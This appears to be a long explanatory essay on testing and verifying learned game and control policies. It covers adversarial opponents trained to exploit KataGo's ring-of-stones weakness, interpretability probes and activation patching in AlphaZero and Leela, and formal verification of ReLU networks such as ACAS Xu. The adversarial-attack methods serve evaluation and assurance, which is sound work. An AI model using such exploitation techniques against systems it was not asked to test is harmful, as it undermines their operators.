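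Another reasonable complaint is that the attackers had unusual advantages. They had a copy of the network that never changed, millions of games to practise on and the network's move probabilities for any position. A company could make such training harder by keeping its system on its own servers and limiting queries. But the attackers needed this access mainly to discover the weakness. Once the ring was known, a human could use it against programs the researchers had never trained against, including closed ones such as FineArt. Even the opponent program, which loses to novices, won a small share of its games against other programs without any further training, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

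The system's owner already has all of this access. A developer or regulator who can run the system in a simulator can make the same attack before release, and has no good reason to test under limits that an outsider might one day get around.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, since optimal play in Go is out of reach. A half-point loss after deep calculation by its opponent would have been unsurprising, but KataGo lost nearly every game through a blunder that an amateur would avoid. Tseng and colleagues therefore set a standard short of perfection: a program should not make game-losing mistakes that a human wouldn't make, and beating it should take a lot of computation. None of the three defences met this standard.

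I am still unsure whether Go is typical. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and evidence from one game isn't enough to tell.

### Fresh opponents in other experiments

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues developed a similar test, called approximate best response. It is approximate because it trains a strong opponent against a frozen policy without guaranteeing that the opponent is the best possible one. They applied it to a copy of AlphaZero that plays Go. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% when the network had 800 visits, at which it probably played at least as well as a top-200 professional. Timbers and colleagues, attacking a different program, therefore also found that strength in ordinary games was a poor guide to exploitability.

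Savcı used the same idea in 2026 to compare ways of training. He trained small programs that play without search on four board games, froze them, and gave a fresh opponent 400 rounds of updates to learn to beat each one. One method was simple self-play. Two others pulled the policy towards its own past during training, one towards a running average and the other towards a snapshot that changed at intervals. DeepNash, the Stratego program, used the snapshot method.

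| Game | Simple self-play | Running average | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% | 67% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 43% | 52% |
| Hex | 93% | 92% | 89% |

The figures are the fresh opponent's win rates, so lower is better. In Connect Four and Othello, simple self-play left policies that were easy to beat, and the other two methods helped a lot. In Animal Shogi, a form of shogi on a three-by-four board, simple self-play did best. In a separate check, its opponents' win rate fell steadily as training went on, from 52% to 35% to 28%. Self-play therefore doesn't leave large weaknesses in every game, so a buyer can neither assume them nor rule them out. In Hex, every policy was so weak that the comparison was uninformative.

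These programs are far smaller than KataGo, and 400 rounds is a short attack. The 25% for Animal Shogi shows that the policy withstood an opponent of that kind trained for that long, but a longer attack might have done better.

### When the search finds nothing

Finding a failure proves that the program can fail. The game record shows the failure, researchers can rerun the frozen program to confirm it, and earlier successes do not count against it, however many there were. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed one.

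In the nine-round experiment, the opponents from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that those versions were robust. But the ninth opponent beat all of them, even when they used a lot of search, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier opponents had merely got stuck during training. Against the final version, the separate opponent won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The ninth opponent won 42%, even though KataGo had sixteen times as much search.

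Winning many games against one opponent doesn't show how a system will do against another. After it was patched, KataGo won 1,000 straight games against the opponent that relied on early passing, which means it loses to that opponent at most about 0.3% of the time. The ring opponent then beat the patched KataGo in every game.

A successful search doesn't find every flaw either. Once an opponent has learned one way to win, training does little to push it toward others. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer expects any single opponent to find one or two flaws more or less by chance and miss many others. So even after a flaw is repaired and the attack fails, another search is needed to look for the rest.

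Human searches have the same limits. Pim Niemeijer spent three weeks looking for a weakness in Ataraxos and won one game out of twenty. That is a good sign, but Go players had three years with KataGo and missed the weakness that a trained opponent later found.

When a search finds no failures, the significance of that result depends on how much compute the search used compared with the system's own training, what access the attackers had, and how many separate attempts they made from different starting points. It also depends on whether the same method can find a weakness that is known to exist. For Go, the method can be tested on the 2022 version of KataGo, which is still available. For other tasks, a developer can deliberately train a flaw into a copy of the system. If the search misses the known weakness, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that there are none.

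## Looking inside the network for what it has learned

Training an opponent against a network requires only the network's outputs. Engineers with access to the network can also read its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a move. AlphaZero's network processes a chess position in 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 activations, which are hard to interpret because they have no labels. If researchers could work out which activations track a threatened king or an exchange of queens, an assessor might see where the network is likely to go wrong before it loses a game.

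### Reading chess concepts with probes

The standard tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human chess concepts in a program trained without any human games.

They defined each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others, such as mobility and king safety, from the named terms in the 2016 version of Stockfish. To train a probe for one concept, they ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network, recorded the activations at one layer and fitted a weighted sum:

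prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations. The fitting procedure chooses the w's and b that bring the prediction as close as possible to the concept's true value, without changing the network's weights. A penalty pushes most of the w's to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. The researchers repeated this for every concept at every layer, in many versions of the network saved during training.

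They then scored each probe on 30,000 new positions:

r² = 1 − (probe's total squared error) / (total squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that coin-flipping gets 0 and perfect answers get 1.

A probe's high score means little without a comparison, because a powerful enough probe could compute almost any concept from the raw position, whether or not the network had learned it. McGrath and colleagues therefore used simple probes and also trained them on the raw input and on a network with random weights. If a probe does well at layer 10 of the trained network but badly in both comparisons, training has led the network to compute something close to the concept.

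Many concepts passed this test. In a longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation, from layer 10 of networks with at least 64,000 training steps. Probes also accurately detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which requires looking at least one move ahead.

For many concepts, scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps, then rose quickly. Across the network's layers, scores usually levelled off after about layer 10. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts. Material began to matter after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility didn't matter much until about 32,000.

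The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, compared games between versions of the program before he saw these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely, while the version from step 32,000 valued them soundly. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games between the two. Kramnik attributed the main differences between later versions to king safety. His account matches the order in which the concepts appeared, which makes it less likely that the probes were picking up something irrelevant.

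Some concepts, mostly about pawns, had low scores throughout, and a few stayed near zero. The network may still encode these concepts in a form that a weighted sum of a few activations can't capture. In well-trained networks, threats and material were easier to read from early layers than from late ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in another chess network of grandmaster strength, from up to 85% accuracy in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. Human concepts seem to describe these networks least well in the layers closest to the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues also searched automatically for patterns in AlphaZero's later layers and could not explain most of those they found.

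### Information that the network may not use

A high probe score shows that someone can read a concept from the activations, but not that the network's later layers use it. The network may also have computed something that usually goes along with the concept, such as the number of enemy pieces near the king instead of the king's safety. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation and can't settle either question.

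One way to narrow the gap is to test whether the network plays as if it had the concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* for an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which two players fill cells on a board, each trying to connect two opposite edges. Hex players learn standard patterns such as the "bridge", in which two pieces are linked by two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other to connect the pieces.

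For each of nine patterns, the researchers trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether a board contained the pattern. As a control, they trained probes on boards whose cells had all been rearranged in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns. They subtracted the accuracy of these control probes, and the remaining accuracy still showed that the patterns could be detected in the activations. The researchers then built 100 test positions for each pattern that helps a player connect. The program wins from these positions if it plays the replies the pattern requires and loses otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win.

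During training, the program passed these tests with tree search before it could pass them using its policy alone. This fits the training cycle, in which the network learns to imitate the search.

Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake there. In addition, the opponent was about to win in every test position, so a program could have passed some of the tests through a general tendency to block.

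### Concepts missing from human games

Probes can find only concepts that someone has defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of AlphaZero for concepts that human players may not have.

They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they took the line of play that the tree search chose and some worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation, that satisfied this condition at every step:

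v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a worse line. Many lists of weights satisfy the condition, so the researchers took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. The result is a candidate concept, something the chosen line has more of than the worse lines. They also reversed the condition to find things the chosen line has less of.

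To find the candidates that could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reproduce each remaining v better than patterns in human games could, and dropped 27.1% of those.

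In the last step, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
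| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last result as 7 of 15, but its percentages and the design of the study imply 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares farther along the diagonal, which provoked a pawn move in front of the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could sacrifice the queen three moves later and still stand better, whereas without it the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

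Together, the four players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.12. That looks too small, because their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest.

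The reason for the gain is less clear. No comparison group studied other puzzles from AlphaZero's games, and the researchers acknowledge that the sessions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. They call the study a proof of concept. It supports the claim that top players can learn something from examples selected this way, but with four players and four puzzles per concept before and after the sessions, it can't show that they learned the particular concept that v represents.

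An assessor would also want a description of the concept, but the method produces examples instead. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop puzzle and another based on the same concept, then admit that it may not be clear what the two have in common.

### Replacing part of the activity

Researchers can test whether the network uses a piece of information by changing the activations and seeing whether the move changes. Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero. The network studied has 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has computed for one square and leave the others alone.

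In a method called activation patching, they first run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives to the right move. They then alter the position slightly, for instance by removing a pawn, so that the move is no longer right, and save the activations from that run. Finally they run the original position again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with the saved ones. They measure how far the log-odds of the right move fall:

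log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the move. A large fall means the network used something it had computed for that square. Researchers look for alterations that change Leela's output but have little effect on a weaker network's, so that the test covers more than the obvious features of the position.

Jenner and colleagues used this method in 2024 to show that Leela's network looks ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe and build on these experiments. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solves but are hard for weaker networks. In a typical puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player follows up with the third move of the line.

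Before any of these moves had been played, replacing the activations for the square where the follow-up would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from that square to the square where the first move lands. In any one position this component has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares, and cutting just the relevant one clearly lowered the odds of the right move. Probes could also read the follow-up from the activations. So the network has evidently learned to look some way ahead by learning to imitate a search, although it runs no tree search itself.

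Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines. Replacing the activations for the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move, the player's fourth, only occasionally, though more often than a probe of a network with random weights. Cruz suggests this is close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. In a separate set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares essential to one line often made the network switch to the other, so it apparently computes more than one line at a time.

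The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The component Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single component stood out. An assessor who finds how a network handles one kind of position can't assume it handles other kinds the same way.

Cruz also found information in the network that had no obvious use. Probes could read the opponent's replies from the activations, but replacing the activations for those squares had no significant direct effect on the choice of move. The replies may still matter indirectly, since patching one square at a time can miss an effect spread over many parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues warn that changing activations can also put a network into a state that never occurs in play, where what it does next may be meaningless.

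Networks also learn to look ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sandmann and colleagues report that Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found planning in networks that play the game and showed that the parts responsible affect what the networks do. Bush and colleagues studied a program trained by a "model-free" method, which gives it no built-in way to work out what its moves lead to. Networks can therefore learn to plan without a tree search to imitate.

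### Right answers that the network overrides

A network that looks ahead can still fail to play the moves its look-ahead points to. Sandmann and colleagues tested the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, and found thousands of positions where this happens.

They first read a policy from every layer. To see what the network would play after six layers, for example, they removed the contributions of the remaining nine and sent the result to the part that produces move probabilities. In a tournament between these partial networks, the Elo rating was 993 after six layers, 1,082 after eleven, 1,670 after fourteen and 2,268 for the full network, so most of the strength came from the last few layers.

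In some puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 of them using almost the same criteria that produced 23,601 solved ones. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each later move in the winning line, given the correct moves before it. So in these puzzles the network can play the rest of the winning line but doesn't play the first move.

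In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. The first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

In the forgotten puzzles, the network had computed the winning line, and the computation was still affecting the output, but something else outweighed it. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on these puzzles and got the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Replacing the activations for the follow-up's square still lowered the odds of the right move. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the one connection that carries the follow-up had more effect than cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting that connection reduced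 the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes decoded the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Much of that happens in the network's last processing step. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the network still ranks the right move first just before that step.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the one after the move its policy preferred. An assessor could look for this kind of disagreement between the two outputs without knowing the right answer, but the check would be practical only if they seldom disagree when the policy is right.

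#### The preference for safe play

The researchers measured what each layer's policy favours to find out what was outweighing the look-ahead. They used Stockfish to compute how much each legal move would change a term such as king safety, then averaged the changes, weighted by the probability the layer gave each move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

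They then tried to weaken this preference. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they worked out which direction of change in the activations would make the final policy care more about reducing the opponent's threats. At the next-to-last layer, they pushed the activations the opposite way:

h′ = h − 0.5 × s × u

Here h is the activations of one square, s is their average size and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the direction, layer and strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, and left out the few that appeared in both sets. On that separate set, the change made the network solve 519 puzzles it had failed before and fail 129 it had solved, a much better result than pushes in random directions gave.

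This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the mistakes, but I am less sure that it is the whole explanation. On the separate set, the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It therefore does more than recover answers the network had already found, and may work partly by encouraging checks and captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues considered this possibility and found that three of their four safety terms steer the network better than their connection with such moves would predict. They acknowledge that they haven't explained how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one.

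When the researchers ran the original self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the training target was sound. The network would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. A sacrifice usually loses, so caution works well in most self-play games. It leads to mistakes in positions that self-play rarely or never reaches, as with the rings that KataGo misjudged.

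#### What search repairs

Leela normally plays with tree search, which finds most of these moves. The table shows how often Leela plays the right first move with its normal policy and with a policy read from the next-to-last layer.

| Search limit (positions) | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, last layer skipped | Solved puzzles, last layer skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
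| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With its normal policy, the program gets nearly all of the solved puzzles right at every setting. If it played with little or no search, removing the last layer would be a poor repair, because the program would fail almost a quarter of the puzzles it now solves. When the program searches a few hundred positions, the last layer makes little difference. An assessor who examined only the network would have found a real fault but overestimated how much it matters to the program people use.

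### From a mechanism to a prediction

A network's move depends on many contributions, and finding one that computes the right answer doesn't show whether it will outweigh the rest. Jenner and colleagues correctly identified a mechanism in Leela's network that looks ahead and affects the move. But in well over a thousand puzzles, the network computed a mate in two and played a different move. Predicting the move would also require knowing about the preference for safety and how strong it was in each position.

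Inferring from a failure that the network lacks an ability is just as unreliable. An assessor who saw it miss a checkmate might conclude that it couldn't calculate that far, when it had calculated the line and played something else. It could still use the ability in a different position or after a small change to its weights. So a developer who relies on a system being unable to do something needs better evidence than its failure in tests.

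These experiments are most useful for deciding what to test. The work on Leela suggests that the program will miss winning sacrifices when it does little search. A tester can check this by collecting positions with winning sacrifices and running the complete program on them, with as much search as it will have in actual use. As with other chess puzzles, the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary games, so the tester would also have to find out how often such positions come up.

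Generating such hypotheses can take little computation. Sandmann and colleagues estimate that their main experiments would take two or three days on a workstation with two graphics cards, whereas training the opponent that found KataGo's weakness with rings of stones took 2,223 GPU-days. The comparison is rough because the two projects studied different games. Inspection also requires access to the network's activations, which the buyer of a system may not have. In the studies of human concepts, it also required people who knew which concepts to look for.

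No one has yet produced a complete account of how AlphaZero or Leela chooses its moves, and an account of one network might not apply to another. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights. Probing gave similar results in the two runs that they compared in full. But in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, two of four networks assigned about 90% probability to one standard reply, and the other two assigned almost as much to another. Human experts consider both replies equally good, so the difference is harmless here. Where one of the choices is dangerous, the assessor has to examine the network that will be used, and examine it again after retraining.

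## Proving that a learned policy keeps a rule

A network computes its output through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple on-off steps. Engineers can therefore calculate limits on what it can output, even if they don't know what its activations stand for. Haque and colleagues verified a rule by running Leela on every position in the three-piece endgames. A robot's sensors can produce far too many readings to test one by one, so a proof has to cover whole ranges of readings at once.

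Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the usual form of such a proof. It involves a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and it establishes that:

for every x in X, f(x) is not in Y

Their example is a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The network takes in the distances and the direction of the goal and scores three actions, "forward", "left" and "right". The robot takes the action with the highest score. X contains the readings for an obstacle straight ahead, with a margin on each number for sensor noise. Y contains every output in which "forward" scores highest. If engineers prove the statement, the robot will never choose "forward" on any reading in X, including those nobody has tried.

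The rule has to match the way the robot picks its actions. If the robot picked them at random according to its policy's probabilities, even a 0.1% chance of "forward" would eventually lead it to break the rule.

Some verification tools search X for an input that leads to a forbidden output. If they find one, engineers can run the network on it to confirm the failure. Other tools calculate a range certain to contain every output the network can produce from X. If that range contains no forbidden outputs, this proves that the network keeps the rule on X. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated range is usually wider than the true one.

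### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, a very common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the rule is that the output must never exceed 1.

The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1. The same goes for the other ReLU, so the method shows only that the output lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the rule. The true maximum is 1, but the method overestimates it because it treats the two terms as unrelated. An output of 2 would require a to be both 1 and 0.

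Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If a ≥ b, the second term is 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1.
- If b ≥ a, the first term is 0 and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls under at least one of these cases, so the rule holds for every input. Within each case, the on-off steps have fixed settings, so the network reduces to simple arithmetic.

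A tool can also split the inputs and leave the ReLUs alone. Here it is enough to cut each input range in half and repeat the simple range calculation for each quarter:

| a | b | First term at most | Second term at most | Output at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

A cleverer calculation needs no splitting at all. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never greater than (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs with this straight line gives:

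output ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a's and b's cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, preserve the relationship between the two terms. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the real ReLUs add up, so the best tools combine linear bounds with splitting.

### How the cases multiply

Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten ReLUs allow 1,024, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools can skip most of these combinations. For example, if a ReLU's input is positive throughout X, the tool can skip every combination in which that ReLU is off.

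In *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the researchers proved that checking rules of this kind for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof shows how to turn a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z" and asks whether some choice of true and false values makes them all true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as:

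clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x + y + (1 − z)))

If at least one part is true, the inner sum is 1 or more, the ReLU gives 0 and the clause comes out as 1. If x and y are 0 and z is 1, all three parts are false and the clause comes out as 0. The network then adds up the clauses. Its output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. (Further ReLUs deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

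A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, along with many other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

This result is about the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. In 2026, an annual contest for verification tools included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools got all 100 networks right (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

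### Advice for aircraft on a collision course

The classic application is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid others. Its developers had calculated the best advice for each situation from a mathematical model and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. The networks learned to imitate the table, not from rules alone, but the same verification methods apply because they use only the finished weights.

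Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side. Katz and colleagues checked ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never say "clear" in certain cases with an intruder directly ahead (two rules) | 42 | Both proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
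| Keep the score for "clear" within a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never rate "clear" the worst option under similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Advise a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Never advise a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
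| After "weak left", say only "clear" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable, and the fault was in the rule. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. The failure after "weak left" was a real error, in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed this, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

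Each of these rules concerns one piece of advice at one moment. None states that the aircraft will not collide, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu questions that once took hours or days are now routine. The 2026 contest included 186 of them and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered all 186, proving that the rule held in 139 cases and finding violations in the other 47. The table shows the best result on this set of questions and three others.

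| Task | Weights per network | Inputs that each proof covers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded region, described by 2 to 6 numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one picture | 160 of 200 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixels in one picture | 18 of 18 |

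VGGNet16 is a little larger than the Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, but each proof about it covers only images close to one picture. The networks that the tools verified over a whole region of states have a few thousand weights. To prove that Leela never turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, engineers would first have to describe the set of all won positions, and nobody can write that set as a few ranges of numbers. The proof would also have to cover the tree search.

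Verification tools can also have bugs. In the main part of the contest, the judges marked one answer by the winner, α,β-CROWN, as incorrect, and 94 by NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The judges can check a reported violation by running the network on that input, but they have no equally simple check for a reported proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions in a set about small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a violation among the other 77, but that is only weak support for ACT, because the people who set the questions had removed those with violations that a standard search could find.

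Ladner and colleagues hope that the contest will eventually require tools to write out their proofs so that another program can check them. Who or what wrote a tool would then matter less. Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, and it gave no incorrect answers in the main part of the contest.

### From one decision to a whole journey

A robot can make an acceptable choice at every step and still end up in trouble, because small errors add up. To prove anything about a whole journey, engineers need a model of how the world responds to each action. They start with a set of possible states, calculate a range that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, check it for collisions, and repeat. Each calculated range is a little too wide, and the excess carries over into the next. If every step made the range 5% too wide, it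 would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, and would probably include collisions the robot could never have.

Engineers can avoid this by finding a set of safe states that the robot never leaves. They prove that from every state in the set, the policy's next action leads to a state in the set. This one-step proof covers a journey of any length. The simple controllers in the contest came with rules of this type. Finding a suitable set is the difficult part. In many applications another network has to learn it, and engineers have to verify that network too.

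Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain how to write rules about the order of events in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Their example is an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. To check such a rule, a verifier has to track both the state of the building and how much of the rule the robot has fulfilled, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

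Probabilistic methods can handle larger problems, but with less certainty. They estimate the probability that the policy will break the rule, or set an upper limit on it. The result usually depends on how often each situation occurs, as it does with a test record.

Knowing where a policy fails can also be useful. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map the unsafe inputs of a small network. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Developers can use such a map to decide where the policy needs more training, but they can't assume that inputs outside it are safe.

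### Rice's theorem

People sometimes argue that mathematics rules out proving that a learned policy keeps a rule. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that universal verification of general-purpose AI is impossible, and cites Rice's theorem as one of the reasons. Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than of how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

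Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "fire". Someone could take any program P, suppress its output, and add an instruction to print "fire" when P finishes. The checker's answer for this new program would reveal whether P ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem does not apply to a fixed network, which always finishes after a known number of steps. If each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible inputs. Whether the network keeps a rule is therefore decidable, since a computer could in principle try them all, but at a billion per second this would take about 5 × 10³¹ years. Katz and colleagues answered many such questions within hours by splitting cases. Their method would work even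 if there were infinitely many inputs, because the ReLUs have only finitely many combinations of settings.

Even if it must handle any program, a checker can approve only the programs it proves safe and reject the rest. Rice's theorem implies that it will reject some harmless programs, or never finish checking them. That may be acceptable if developers can redesign a rejected system to make it easier to prove safe.

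The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, since its behaviour depends on code that nobody has seen in advance. Operators can make the question decidable again by limiting the time and memory those programs use, but the number of cases to check is still enormous.

*The Verification Gap* also claims that an effective safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees, which is false for at least some rules. The code that stops AlphaZero from playing illegal moves is a few lines long, and it would work just as well with a network a thousand times larger.

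### Defining the obstacle

The rule "never steer into an obstacle" is about objects in the world, but the network receives only numbers. Someone has to decide which numbers mean there is an obstacle, and more computing power would not remove the need for that decision.

The set X in the lidar example contains readings close to one typical reading of an obstacle straight ahead. But laser light can pass through a glass door, so a robot facing one may get readings like those from an open corridor. These readings would lie outside X, and the robot could hit the door without breaking the rule that the engineers proved it keeps. If the engineers extended X to include such readings, the rule would also stop the robot from driving down open corridors.

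It is even harder with a camera, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a car. Researchers sometimes replace the camera with a second network trained to generate pictures. One set of questions in the 2026 contest concerned a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The image generator takes in the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the scenery, and the controller steers by the resulting picture. Together they form one network with only four inputs, and nine tools answered all 60 questions about it. But the answers cover only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway at sunset.

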